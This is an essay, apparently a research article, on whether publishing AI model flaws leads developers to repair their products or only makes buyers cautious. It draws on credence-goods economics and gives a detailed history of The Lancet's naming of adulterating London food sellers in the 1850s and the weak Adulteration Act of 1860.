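# Whether public exposure of AI model flaws changes what deployers do or only makes buyers cautious

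## Public exposure and the responses it can produce

Public exposure occurs when someone outside a firm publishes evidence that one of the firm's products is defective. In the 1850s, for example, the medical journal *The Lancet* printed the names of London shopkeepers who sold adulterated food. Researchers, journalists and testing organisations now publish similar findings about artificial intelligence (AI), for example, that a chatbot gives wrong answers or that a hospital program misses sick patients.

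After a flaw is exposed, the firm may repair the product. A legislature may write a rule, as the US Congress did with the Meat Inspection Act of 1906. Or the product may stay the same while its users learn to be careful. These outcomes can be hard to tell apart because in each one the public knows more and some of the harm goes away. They differ in who acts to reduce the harm and who remains unprotected.

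### The parties, and their counterparts in the food trade

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of the leading AI companies, uses "developer" to mean a company that trains a model or significantly extends what an existing model can do. A deployer puts an AI system to use on or for other people, whether or not it built the system. A hospital that runs a warning program it bought on its patients is a deployer. It is also the developer's customer, so "buyer" can mean either the hospital or an ordinary chatbot user.

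The AI developer corresponds to the food manufacturer, the deployer to the shopkeeper, and the buyer to the shop's customer. The outside tester corresponds to the analyst, a chemist who examined food samples. In Britain, local authorities later appointed public analysts, whose certificates could support a prosecution. The regulator or court corresponds to the magistrate, who could impose a fine.

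The match is inexact in several places. One company often fills two of the roles, since many developers sell their chatbots directly to the public. The person harmed by an AI error may also not have bought the product. A patient, for example, does not choose the hospital's software and cannot switch it for another brand.

An AI system can change while it is being tested, unlike a packet of coffee on a chemist's bench. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version without notice when demand is high, and that outsiders have little means of telling. A finding can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. The same property makes repair easier, because a developer that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once, while a food manufacturer could not change tins already in customers' homes.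 Anyone can put questions to a public chatbot, just as anyone could buy the coffee, but a tester who wants to see a model's inner workings or training data needs the developer's permission.

The largest difference between adulterated coffee and a flawed AI model may be intent. A grocer who put chicory in the coffee knew it was there, but developers do not add wrong answers to a chatbot for profit and may not know about a fault until somebody finds it. The chemist who tested the coffee also had a fairly clear idea of what it should contain, whereas the science of measuring AI safety is still new.

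### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a coat in the shop and judge a restaurant meal by eating it, but they may never learn the quality of a third class, credence goods. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) credit the idea to Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who added the class in 1973. Dulleck and Kerschbamer define credence goods fairly narrowly, as goods where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. For example, a motorist whose car runs again after a repair cannot tell whether it needed a new part, or even whether the mechanic fitted one.

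In the wider sense of the term, a credence good is one whose quality stays hidden even after use. Watered milk is an example, and so is much of what a chatbot produces. Someone who asks a medical question because she does not know the answer will struggle to judge the reply. Some errors are obvious, such as code that will not run, but many look exactly like correct answers.

When buyers can't judge quality, honest sellers are hurt as well as buyers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) makes the classic argument using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The owner of a used car knows how good it is and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price, which reflects the quality of the average car. Owners of better-than-average cars would lose by selling, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on offer then falls, buyers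 offer less, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw.

In a simple model, this can stop trade entirely. Suppose that the value of cars to their owners is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every sale would benefit both sides. At a price *p*, only owners who value their car at less than *p* will sell. The cars on offer are therefore worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4 to a buyer. Because this is less than the price, whatever the price is, no car is sold.

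Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonest trade includes both the money customers lose to cheats and the legitimate business that cheats drive out. He gave the example of Indian bazaars, where sellers added stones to rice that matched the grains in colour and shape, and housewives had to pick through it by hand. Brundage and colleagues expect the same mechanism in AI, where a careless developer can make claims similar to a careful one's while spending less on safety work.

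Akerlof also listed remedies, including brand names, licensing and guarantees. Brand names help because a disappointed customer can stop buying from the brand. This works for cars, whose owners learn about their quality by driving them, but much less well for credence goods, whose flaws the customer may never discover. An outside test can supply the missing information by measuring a named product.

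### Who carries the risk in law

In Akerlof's account, a guarantee moves the risk of poor quality from the buyer to the seller. The law can do the same even if the seller offers no guarantee. Under *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware", the buyer bears the risk of a bad purchase. Strict liability makes the seller liable for a defective product without proof that he knew of the defect or intended it. Intermediate rules make the seller liable only if he knew of the defect or was careless.

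The legal effect of a published finding depends on the liability rule. Under *caveat emptor*, it is little more than a warning to buyers. Where liability requires knowledge, the finding can help show that a seller who kept selling the product after publication knew about the flaw. Under strict liability, the defect is enough, so a sound test result provides most of the proof needed.

Economic theory gives liability a large role. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers of credence goods have reason to behave honestly if customers can verify what they received or if a liability rule protects them from inadequate treatment. This assumes that customers are much alike and that going to a second expert after the first diagnosis would be wasteful. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports experiments in which AI agents played both expert and customer. In one-off dealings, only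 liability solved the problem. Human customers were harder to reassure, and roughly 20% stayed away from a human expert even with liability in force.

### Four responses

Exposure can lead to four responses, and more than one can follow from the same publication.

1. The named firm repairs its product.
2. Firms that the publication did not name repair theirs, perhaps because they expect to be next.
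3. An enforceable standard follows, meaning a stated requirement that an authority can test for and penalise.
4. Buyers become cautious. They check, avoid or distrust the product, which stays as it was.

Users checking answers is a poor substitute for the developer fixing the system, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, each from a different user, and gets 10 wrong, and an outsider publishes the figure. If the developer repairs the system, it gets only 2 wrong. Suppose instead that the developer does nothing and half the users start checking their answers. If errors fall evenly on those who check and those who don't, and a check always catches an error, 5 users still accept a wrong answer, compared with at most 2 after the repair.

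| Per 100 answers | Before publication | Developer repairs | No repair, half the users check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers given | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Users misled | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Checks made by users | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Who bears the cost | 10 misled users | The developer, and 2 misled users | 50 users who check, and 5 misled users |

Of the 50 checks, 45 find nothing wrong. If each takes six minutes, users spend five hours on every hundred answers, or an hour for each error caught, and this continues until the product changes. The developer's repair is mostly a one-off expense, some of which it may recover through the price it charges. Caution would protect as many people as the repair does only if 80 users in 100 checked. These figures generously assume that checking catches every error. If users miss one in five of the errors in the answers they check, the number misled rises from 5 to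 6.

Harm falls from 10 to 2 in the first version and from 10 to 5 in the second. Someone who counted only complaints or injuries could mistake the second drop for a partial repair, even though the chatbot is as bad as before.

Real buyers are also less consistent than the invented ones. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make 30 decisions each about loan applications, skin images and hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could use their own judgment or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Without labels, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common, and they learned little from 30 rounds of feedback.

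Some participants saw an imperfect accuracy label, on which a third of the bad systems also scored well. The label did not change how often people used AI, but it did help them choose. Out of a possible 300 coins per task, average earnings rose by about 36 when three systems in ten were bad and by about 24 when six were. When nine in ten were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Another group had full information and could identify the one good system with certainty, but used it for only 57.7% of their decisions. Information can therefore improve buyers' choices and still leave them avoiding a product that would have served them well. The experiment fixed the quality of the systems in advance, so it did not test whether labels would push sellers to improve.

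Buyers' caution can also outlast the defect. Brundage and colleagues cite the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, in which baby formula containing the chemical melamine put thousands of infants in hospital. The government recalled milk, but distrust of Chinese milk products lasted for at least a decade and spread well beyond the producer at fault.

### Earlier comparisons of food and AI

Several writers have compared AI regulation with the history of food regulation, mostly to argue about what the law should say. The most detailed comparison is Lindsey (2026), *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a student Note in the *Washington University Law Review*. Lindsey judges S.B. 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, against older statutes. The Note finds the American food laws of 1906 too narrow, too dependent on acting after the harm, and too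 open to industry influence, and sees the same faults in the bill. The bill's coverage depended on training inputs, applying to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 needed about 3% of that computation but outscored leading models from a few months earlier on one test of capability.

Lindsey's steamboat history is more relevant to what makes a standard enforceable. An 1838 act required American inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe". An 1852 act prescribed materials and pressure tests but left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 people or more. Congress didn't create a central inspection service until 1871. Lindsey concludes that AI law needs technical expertise, central oversight and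 rules that can adapt. He also warns against excessive restriction, citing Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited road vehicles to four miles an hour and required a man with a flag in front of them.

*What artificial butter tells us about Artificial Intelligence*, a short piece by Kayser-Bril for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares chatbot users to the people who bought artificial butter a century ago. They bought millions of tons of it because it was cheap, though almost all of them would have preferred real butter. He thinks many people turn to chatbots for psychological or medical advice in the same way, because professionals are too expensive or too far away. If he is right, warnings will do little for the people who most need protection, since they already know they are getting second best. The difference he sees is that governments acted harshly against artificial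 butter. France practically forbade its sale from 1897, and everywhere the product had to be called margarine. But much of the campaign was a defence of butter as a national symbol, which makes it a less encouraging precedent.

Others use the comparison more briefly. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, holds that algorithms will eventually need regulation like that for food and drugs. *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework*, an undated post by Forum AI, likens AI companies to the meatpackers before 1906 and recommends private certification. Forum AI evaluates models itself, so it has an interest in that recommendation.

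### Five questions for any case

None of these comparisons follows a particular product from the day its flaws were made public to a second measurement. Identifying which of the four responses occurred requires fairly specific information.

- Whom did the publication name? A report on "some grocers" or "leading chatbots" gives no single firm much to fear.
- Did anyone re-test the same products afterwards? Without a re-test, an announced repair is only the firm's word.
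- Was there an unnamed comparison firm, a similar one that the first report left out? Suppose a named firm's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while an unnamed rival's falls from 10% to 7%. Products in the trade were improving anyway, and naming accounts for perhaps five of the eight points. The estimate will be too low if the rival improved because it feared exposure itself.
- Who paid for the testing? A tester who depends on a developer for access to its next model has a reason to soften the findings, as Brundage and colleagues point out. If customers have to pay for their own tests, the cost has gone back to the buyer.
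- What penalty applied? It might be lost sales, damages, a fine or removal from the market. Its size means little without the chance of having to pay it: a fine of £100 with a one-in-ten risk of conviction costs £10 on average, and a trader who makes £20 from the defect will keep it.

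## The Lancet names London's food sellers, 1851–1862

In 1820 Friedrich Accum, a German chemist working in London, published *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food, and Culinary Poisons*. The book described alum in bread, narcotic berries in beer, copper in green pickles and poisonous colours in sweets. It also taught readers to test food at home. They could chop up a pickle and pour diluted ammonia over it, and if the liquid turned blue, the pickle contained copper. Accum named some offending tradesmen, but the courts had already convicted most of them.

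Accum's career in Britain ended soon afterwards. The Royal Institution, a scientific body in London, accused him of tearing pages out of its library books, and in 1821 he left for Germany instead of standing trial. Adulteration continued, and most of the coloured sweets in tests published by *The Lancet* in 1831 contained dangerous mineral colours. Clayton says in *Arthur Hill Hassall, Physician & Sanitary Reformer* (1908) that Accum's book and others like it "led to no practical result". Thomas Wakley, the founder and editor of *The Lancet*, told a parliamentary committee in 1856 that adulteration was no more dangerous than forty years earlier but had become much more common.

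Wakley was giving his impression, since nobody had measured adulteration across the food trade in 1820. It is also unclear why Accum's book achieved so little. The scandal may have discredited him, but the book also named few sellers who were still free to cheat, and it left customers to test the food themselves.

### A microscope and a list of names

In May 1850 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Wood, told Parliament that no method could reliably detect chicory, a cheap root that grocers roasted and mixed into ground coffee. In August Arthur Hill Hassall, a London doctor who had written a book on microscopic anatomy, showed that a microscope could detect it. An 1860 Cornhill Magazine article, which Clayton attributes to Hassall, explains that chemical tests worked well for metals and salts but could seldom tell one vegetable powder from another. A microscope could tell them apart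 because each plant has its own structure, and much of it survives grinding and even roasting.

Wakley hired Hassall that month. *The Lancet* would pay for the samples and analyses and take the legal risk of publishing the results. The reports ran as a magazine series from January 1851 to December 1854, under the official-sounding name of the Analytical Sanitary Commission. Hassall did most of the work, with help from the chemist Henry Letheby and an illustrator.

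According to *Cuando alimentarse era peligroso para la salud* (Canales and Carbajal, 2012), a history of food fraud in mid-Victorian Britain, the Commission got its samples by having two trusted people buy goods from shops without saying whom they were for. *The Lancet* then printed the seller's name and address whether or not the sample was genuine. Over the series, it published nearly 3,000 names.

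Earlier writers had mostly attacked trades in general. The *Quarterly Review* observed in 1855, in an article that Clayton reprints in part, that "general denunciations of grocers did not touch individuals of the craft." The reviewer also thought that naming shops would bring out the truth, because a retailer who had not adulterated the goods himself would be quick to blame the manufacturer.

In *Food Adulterations*, his 1855 collection of the reports, Hassall puts most of the blame on manufacturers, roasters and grinders rather than shopkeepers, partly because some of the adulteration needed special machinery. A grocer could therefore be named in print for something his supplier had done. Some reports also named manufacturers, particularly when the maker's name was on the packet, as with cocoa.

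### What the Commission found

Hassall defined adulteration as the intentional addition, for gain or deception, of a substance not indicated by the product's name. Canales and Carbajal added up the published results and found that 1,265 of 2,077 samples of food, drink, tobacco and drugs, or 61%, were adulterated.

The rate of adulteration varied widely between products. All 49 loaves contained alum, a salt that made bread from poor flour look white and light. Chicory or another cheap substitute turned up in 168 of 203 coffees, and all 42 mustards contained wheat flour coloured with turmeric. But only 5 of 52 flours and 21 of 157 tobacco samples were adulterated. Eleven of the 26 milks were between a tenth and a half added water. The Commission also looked in the milk for chalk and sheep's brains, which were rumoured to be in it, and found neither.

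The 61% is probably a little too high by Hassall's own definition. It includes all 87 sugar samples, but in his summaries he identifies only six that apparently had flour or starch added on purpose. The other 81 were mostly just dirty, and all but one of the 72 brown sugars contained mites. Without those 81 samples, the figure falls to 57%.

In 2001 the historian S. D. Smith raised a broader objection, summarised by Canales and Carbajal, that the samples did not represent what Londoners ate. They included 294 samples of coffee and chicory but 49 loaves of bread, because the government's decision to allow the sale of coffee mixed with chicory had made coffee topical. The Commission also did not choose its shops by any method that a modern statistician would accept. Hassall said only that the buyers sometimes tried to cover different classes of shop and different parts of the city.

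Smith is right about the headline figure, which is an average over what the Commission chose to buy. But the bias didn't necessarily make London's food look worse than it was. Nearly half of the bread shops were in and around southern Marylebone, a fairly prosperous district, while the poorer centre and east supplied barely a quarter. Two of the three worst loaves came from those poorer areas. All the milk came from one small, mostly well-off part of the West End. Canales and Carbajal think a fairer sample would have given worse results, though Hassall told the parliamentary committee he had seen no great difference between rich and poor neighbourhoods.

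Defenders of the Commission also pointed out that no seller had successfully sued *The Lancet*. Critics replied that going to court was expensive, and one witness doubted that anybody could examine so many samples accurately. Hassall answered that he could manage up to a hundred a week. He later admitted that his published drawings of London's drinking water had exaggerated the number of foreign bodies in it. The lack of successful lawsuits is therefore only moderate evidence that each result was right. The evidence for bread is stronger, because bakers openly acknowledged using alum, which druggists sold to them mixed with salt as "bakers' stuff".

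### Thirty-four coffee shops, twice

The Commission re-tested shops at least once. A new regulation had allowed grocers to sell coffee mixed with chicory if the packet was labelled as a mixture. The fine for selling it without a label was £100. Hassall's buyers asked for coffee at 34 shops soon after the rule came in, and went back to them a few days later.

| What the 34 shops sold as coffee | First visit | Second visit |
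|---|---|---|
| Genuine coffee | 3 | 9 |
| Coffee with chicory, labelled as a mixture | 21 | 23 |
| Coffee with chicory, no label | 10 | 2 |

Hassall credited his previous report with the improvement. With so few shops, the rise from three genuine coffees to nine could be luck, but the fall from ten unlabelled mixtures to two is harder to explain that way. However, selling an unlabelled mixture carried the £100 fine. Selling a labelled mixture to a customer who had clearly asked for coffee was legal, and it remained as common as before. The grocers seem to have responded to the published names and the penalty together, or perhaps just to the penalty, which some may only recently have heard about.

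The same report covered ten more coffees, and seven were genuine. If these came from shops that *The Lancet* had not yet named, the unnamed shops sold genuine coffee more often than the named ones.

Pepper also improved after a legal penalty. More than half of the samples that Hassall's buyers obtained before a group of recent convictions were adulterated, compared with a much smaller, though still considerable, share of those they bought afterwards.

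In ground chicory, one adulterant may have replaced another. In the first two rounds of tests, 25 of 57 samples contained roasted grain, beans, acorns, sawdust or other fillers. In the third round, only one of 16 samples from grocers' shops contained roasted flour, but several samples in that round left a highly coloured ash, a sign of added red earth.

### The later tests

After 1854 *The Lancet* returned to the subject periodically, with much smaller samples. Canales and Carbajal collect the results, which look encouraging at first.

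| London goods | Earlier test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 168 of 203 adulterated (83%), 1851–54 | 25 of 39 contained chicory (64%), 1857 |
| Sweets with toxic colours | 87 of 101 (86%), 1854 | 24 of 44 (55%), 1858 |
| All goods tested | 1,265 of 2,077 (61%), 1851–54 | 102 of 205 (50%), 1861–62 |

Chicory made up between a fifth and two-thirds of the 1857 coffees. Most of the packets declared it, but on labels that were hard to read. The one definite improvement was that none of the 39 coffees contained anything worse than chicory, whereas 15 of 34 in the Commission's first series had also contained roasted corn, beans or potato flour. But this improvement had come early, since only 2 of the 42 samples in the second report on coffee contained any adulterant besides chicory.

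Whether coffee improved after that depends on what counts as adulteration. The government's tax laboratory examined 4,624 coffees in the financial year beginning in April 1857 and judged only 3% of them adulterated. It was looking for tax fraud, and presumably passed labelled mixtures that *The Lancet* would have condemned. The law had made much of this adulteration legal, and customers who asked for coffee were still being sold chicory.

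The results for sweets are harder to interpret. The later tests took place in November and December 1858, just after a confectioner in Bradford had accidentally used arsenic as a filler and killed about twenty people. If London confectioners gave up toxic colours, they may have done so within weeks because of the deaths, rather than because *The Lancet* had named some of them four years earlier. Clayton writes that Hassall's reports virtually dealt the practice its "death-blow". That is plainly too strong, since more than half of the sweets still contained poisonous pigments.

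Fillers seem to have become worse while the colours improved. In 1854 Hassall found flour in 21 of about a hundred sweets, never more than about 26% by weight, and a form of gypsum in 13. In 1858 only 6 of 50 sweets were unadulterated. Most of the others contained flour or starch, sometimes with the kind of mineral filler that the Bradford confectioner had meant to use, and these fillers made up between a quarter and three-quarters of the sweet. After Bradford the Commission may well have looked for the types of sweet most likely to contain filler. That would explain the increase, but it would also make the two sets of sweets impossible to compare.

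A similar difficulty affects the 1861–62 figures, for which *The Lancet* claimed credit. The first series covered more than forty products and the last only ten, among them coffee, chicory, tea, mustard, bottled fruit and vegetables, and bread. Most of these were among the worst in the first series. In 1851–54, 405 of 543 samples of the products named here (75%) were adulterated. If the later buyers bought them in similar proportions, adulteration fell from about three-quarters to a half, a bigger improvement than in the headline figures. If they bought mostly chicory, which began at 44%, there was no improvement.

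Ingredient prices also changed. Wheat was cheaper when the Commission tested bread in 1851 than at any other time that century. By 1855 it cost over 80% more than the lowest price of 1850–52, which gave bakers a stronger reason to cheat. Septimus Gibbon, a doctor, still found alum in most of the loaves he examined in the Holborn district of London in 1857.

These comparisons lack a group of similar sellers who had no reason to fear exposure. London could hardly provide one, since the Commission's buyers came unannounced and might visit any grocer. Other cities might have provided one, but *The Lancet* did not test them until 1857–58, when it found 69 of 271 samples adulterated in Birmingham, Manchester, Liverpool and Leeds. The journal guessed that adulteration in these cities had been much worse before its reports appeared, but it had no earlier figures to support this. Its methods also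 differed from city to city. The analysts did not look for alum in the bread from Birmingham, Liverpool or Leeds, and they counted watered gin as adulterated in Birmingham but not in Liverpool.

Hassall also tested bread and oatmeal in Edinburgh in 1857 and found no adulteration. Clayton takes this as a sign that the reports had begun to work. Without an earlier test for comparison, the result could equally mean that Edinburgh's bakers had never used much alum.

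### How sellers responded

Some of the sellers *The Lancet* exposed disputed the results. When several bakers denied that their bread contained alum, Hassall tested flour they used and found alum in four samples. This supported his analyses, but it also meant the miller might have added the alum. Other traders asked a professor at the Royal College of Surgeons to speak up for them, but he refused.

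A baker named Alexander Clapperton, who had given up his business five years after *The Lancet* exposed him, complained to the parliamentary committee about his treatment. His case does not prove that naming could ruin a shop, because every other loaf in the Commission's count also contained alum. Customers who left Clapperton had no baker with a clean result to go to.

Claims of purity were common, and many were false. James Robinson, a grocer in Bishopsgate Street, displayed a large notice condemning other shopkeepers' "iniquitous" adulteration of coffee, but his own coffee contained a great deal of chicory. The League Bread Company was founded in 1846 expressly to sell pure bread, and its advertisements cited the approval of a well-known chemist, Andrew Ure. The Commission bought three of its loaves in 1851, and all three contained alum. The company protested, but *The Lancet* stood by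 its finding.

Sellers who passed could use the reports as free publicity. Canales and Carbajal found advertisements for Knight and Sons' coffee and for Hills and Underwood's vinegar that cited a favourable result in *The Lancet*. Thomas Dewar did the same for his mustard, which is odd because all 42 mustards in the Commission's count were adulterated. Publishing good results alongside bad ones therefore rewarded honest sellers as well as penalising dishonest ones. The name of the tester, Hassall, also gained commercial value, and over the following years it appeared in advertisements for cod-liver oil, cornflour and baking powder.

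Investors also saw an opportunity. The General Apothecaries' Company began selling "pure" medicines in 1856, and the Universal Purveyor Company offered families groceries of the best quality and full weight. The London Unadulterated Food Company followed in 1857, with sealed packets that nobody could open without destroying the label. A seal could stop a shopkeeper from tampering with the goods, but the customer still had to trust whoever filled the packet. These companies may have been honest, but the League Bread Company's record is a reason not to rely on their claims alone.

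### What the parliamentary committee heard

In 1855, William Scholefield, an MP for Birmingham, used *The Lancet*'s findings to persuade the House of Commons to set up a Select Committee on adulteration. The committee heard 57 witnesses over two years. Several witnesses who played down the problem made or sold drugs themselves.

The clearest evidence of a changed recipe came from Thomas Blackwell of Crosse & Blackwell, a leading maker of pickles and sauces. He told the Committee that the firm had stopped using copper to keep its pickles green after *The Lancet* drew attention to the practice. No law required the firm to stop. The practice had been general, since Hassall found copper in all 16 of the pickles he tested for it.

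A manufacturer's own statement is weaker evidence than a second analysis, but some later evidence supports it. Clayton quotes a 1903 handbook on food preservation, which says that wood, stoneware and even silver equipment had replaced copper in pickle-making, and gives much of the credit to Hassall and a firm of manufacturers. The change took time to spread. In 1860 the Cornhill Magazine still treated coppered pickles as an everyday danger, and described how to detect the metal by leaving a bright steel knife in the jar until a layer of copper formed on it.

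Pickle-makers may have had more reason than bakers to change. Copper was a recognised poison, while many people thought alum harmless. A large manufacturer also sold under its own name in shops all over the country, so a bad report could hurt its sales everywhere. A baker sold unmarked loaves to his neighbours, who liked their bread white and might have disliked bread made without alum. And because all the bakers tested were using alum, any baker who stopped risked losing customers to the rest.

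A chemist had told the Committee that bread without alum was impossible to find in London. In 1856 a baker called Callard tried to show that some bakers had stopped using alum or had never used it. He advertised in *The Times* for colleagues who would declare that they did not use it. More than forty replied, most of them saying that they never had, but nobody appears to have tested their bread.

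### What buyers did

The reports made people worry. *The Times* covered them at length, the comic magazine *Punch* made jokes about tea that would kill rats, and publishers brought out about twenty books and pamphlets on adulteration. One was a cheap guide that promised simple, inexpensive home tests like those Accum had offered 35 years earlier.

Buyers also began to avoid some products. The Commission found that over 96% of green tea was adulterated, usually with colouring that included the pigment Prussian blue, compared with about 37% of black tea. Green tea had never been the British favourite, and Canales and Carbajal think its bad reputation, which the Commission confirmed, contributed to a fall in consumption. Two tea brokers gave the Committee similar evidence about "lie tea", a mixture of tea dust and sand held together with rice water. Imports from China had grown since 1846, but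 from 1852 lie tea sold for less than it had cost there. Press reports may have been one reason, but so may its very poor quality. Some was still on sale in the mid-1850s.

These buyers avoided a whole class of goods. That hurt honest importers of green tea as well as dishonest ones, but it could still reduce adulteration if shops stopped selling the product.

Shoppers could also try to avoid adulterated food by buying from co-operative stores, which belonged to their customers. Such a store had less to gain from cheating its customers, and its managers could inspect goods for all the members at once. The idea was older than the Commission. A society in Leeds had already acquired its own mill to be sure of its flour, and the London Co-operative Stores opened in 1850, before the first report appeared. But the reports gave the movement a strong argument. The Central Co-operative Agency, founded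 in 1851 to supply a network of such stores, said the recent revelations proved that working people could not buy pure food in ordinary shops. Nobody published a comparison, so it is unknown whether co-operative food was purer.

None of this did much for the poorest customers, who bought small amounts on credit from the nearest shop and could not easily switch to another. Hassall noted that the rich could usually get genuine goods by paying high prices at the best shops, whereas the poor man "can scarcely help himself in the matter". Parliament finally passed a general law against adulteration in 1860, but it left buyers to have the food tested.

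## The Adulteration Act of 1860 leaves testing to the buyer

John Postgate, a Birmingham doctor, had worked for a grocer when he was young and seen how shops tampered with food. He knew of *The Lancet*'s reports, but thought publicity alone would not stop the practice. In January 1854 he asked William Scholefield, one of Birmingham's MPs, to promote a law that would let local authorities appoint analysts. In April Scholefield chaired a conference in the town. It called for officials with the power to examine food on sale, for magistrates to fine offenders, and for a parliamentary inquiry. Later that year Postgate persuaded *The Lancet* to print a circular urging doctors to form local committees and put pressure on Parliament.

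The inquiry began in 1855. Postgate asked the committee for public analysts, inspectors independent of local authorities, and a published list of convicted traders. Hassall wanted a central body of analysts and inspectors. The committee was more cautious in its final report of July 1856. It accepted that adulteration was widespread and hurt the poor most. It recommended that local authorities enforce a new law, with advice from analysts at the General Board of Health. Courts would fine or imprison offenders and publish their names, but only after proof of fraud or danger to health.

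One member, George Moffat, objected even to this. In a rival draft, he argued that adulteration was hard to prove and did not justify state interference. *The Times* and *The Lancet* thought the report too weak. A shopkeeper could avoid punishment by showing that his supplier had deceived him, and they expected many guilty shopkeepers to claim this.

### The case for leaving buyers to judge

In June 1857 Scholefield introduced a bill that would have made local authorities pay for analysts and let officials search shops and warehouses for suspect goods. It punished only sellers who knew their goods were adulterated, and it left out drugs, which Canales and Carbajal suspect was a concession to the pharmacists. Traders still opposed it. John Ingram Travers, a London importer who led the Grocers' Commercial Association, called a meeting of opponents and warned of officials with inquisitorial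 powers in every town. Scholefield withdrew the bill before its second reading, while traders filled the public galleries.

Many of the opponents were protecting their profits, but some of their arguments were reasonable, including one about price. The chairman of a local board of health told the parliamentary committee that harmless additions could be beneficial, especially if they made food cheaper. Some bakers mixed potato into their wheat flour, and in 1860 seven bakery owners told the government that a strict law would make their business unworkable. If Parliament banned such mixtures, poor customers might have to pay more or eat less.

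The reformers answered that grocers could keep selling cheap mixtures under honest names. Low prices were a good reason to let them sell chicory, but not to let them call it coffee. The Cornhill Magazine suggested "mustard condiment" for mustard mixed with flour and turmeric, and "cocoa mixture" for cocoa mixed with sugar and starch. These names would help only if buyers could read them, however. Grocers already had to label coffee that contained chicory, but many used labels that were hard to read.

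Opponents also objected that officials would enter private premises at the ratepayers' expense. This worried shopkeepers, but *The Leader*, a radical weekly that had once called for a society to protect consumers, also opposed the 1860 bill as state interference. The Excise already inspected taxed goods such as tea, coffee and pepper, and even supporters of reform considered its methods heavy-handed and ineffective.

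Reformers replied by citing other countries. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP John Ayshford Wise told the Commons in 1860 that France, Germany, the United States and several other countries had already taken strong measures. Hassall noted that French courts fined and jailed adulterators and posted the sentence beside the shop. Parliament was also willing to intervene in other health matters. By 1854, 182 English towns had local boards of health under an 1848 act that dealt mainly with sewers and water. Canales and Carbajal suggest that cholera and the stench of sewage made drains seem urgent, whereas adulterated food usually harmed people slowly and was hard to blame for any particular illness.

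Finally, several MPs, including the minister Sir George Cornewall Lewis, held to *caveat emptor*, the principle that buyers could look after themselves. John Jackson, a miller from Wakefield, told the parliamentary committee that people knew what was in their flour, and that too much pea or bean would show in its colour and taste. Jackson was not a neutral witness, since an inspector had recently seized 87 sacks of his firm's flour, although the court acquitted him.

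This was the weakest of the arguments. The Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster, wrote in 1860 that the public could not detect the adulterations it suffered from. Atkins (1991) adds in *Sophistication detected*, a history of the milk trade, that many poor customers owed the shopkeeper money and so were in a bad position to complain.

Lewis raised a better objection when he asked, as Hansard records, what would count as "adulterated" or "not pure". The Cornhill Magazine, which wanted a much stronger law, also complained that the bill did not define harmful adulteration, and it predicted endless litigation.

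### Bradford and the price of a law

In October 1858 Joseph Neal, a Bradford confectioner, sent to a druggist in nearby Shipley for "daff", a cheap white powder, such as gypsum, that he used in place of some of the sugar in his peppermint lozenges. The druggist was ill in bed, and his inexperienced assistant supplied 12 pounds of arsenic from the wrong barrel. A market trader named Hardaker bought 40 pounds of the lozenges, at a discount because they looked darker than usual, and sold about five pounds on a Saturday night. About 20 people died and some 200 fell ill.

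Magistrates sent Neal, the druggist and the assistant to trial for manslaughter, but the judge found no case against any of them. Neal said he had to use filler whenever a customer wanted lozenges for less than tenpence a pound, and that this was normal in the trade. The court did not consider whether druggists should sell powders for adulterating food.

The deaths revived the campaign. In January 1859 a public meeting in Manchester, chaired by the mayor, demanded local inspection of food and punishment for anyone who sold harmful mixtures. But the bill Scholefield introduced five weeks later was weaker than the one he had withdrawn in 1857. He had removed shop inspections and left the customer to start a case and pay for the first analysis. Gathorne Hardy, a Conservative, still called it "wholly unfit for its purpose", according to Hansard. The Commons voted for it by 227 to 103, but the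 session ended before it could become law.

Scholefield tried again in 1860 with the government's support. Hardy and some other opponents dropped their opposition, apparently in return for further concessions. The new version removed a clause that would have let the Privy Council, a central government body, appoint extra analysts. It also protected first offenders from having their names published. The bill became law on 6 August 1860.

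| What Postgate and Hassall had asked for | What the Act provided |
|---|---|
| Inspectors to look for adulterated food | None |
| Public analysts | Only where the local authority chose to appoint one |
| A central body to oversee the law | None |
| Penalties that went beyond fines | A fine of up to £5 |
| Publication of convicted traders' names | Only after a second conviction |

*The Lancet* had named sellers after a single purchase, but under the Act a trader could be convicted of selling adulterated food and still keep his name off any official list.

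The Bradford case therefore helped to get a law passed, but the law was weak. It would hardly have helped in Bradford, because its health offence applied only to people who knew that the food contained something harmful, and neither Neal nor Hardaker knew about the arsenic.

### What a customer had to do

Suppose a customer in 1861 suspected her milkman of watering the milk. To use the Act, she had to live or buy her milk in a district that had appointed an analyst. After buying the milk, she had to tell the seller that she meant to have it tested. He then had the right to go with her to the analyst, to make sure she didn't tamper with it on the way. The Cornhill Magazine thought this absurd, and imagined a timid woman travelling ten or twenty miles with the man she was accusing.

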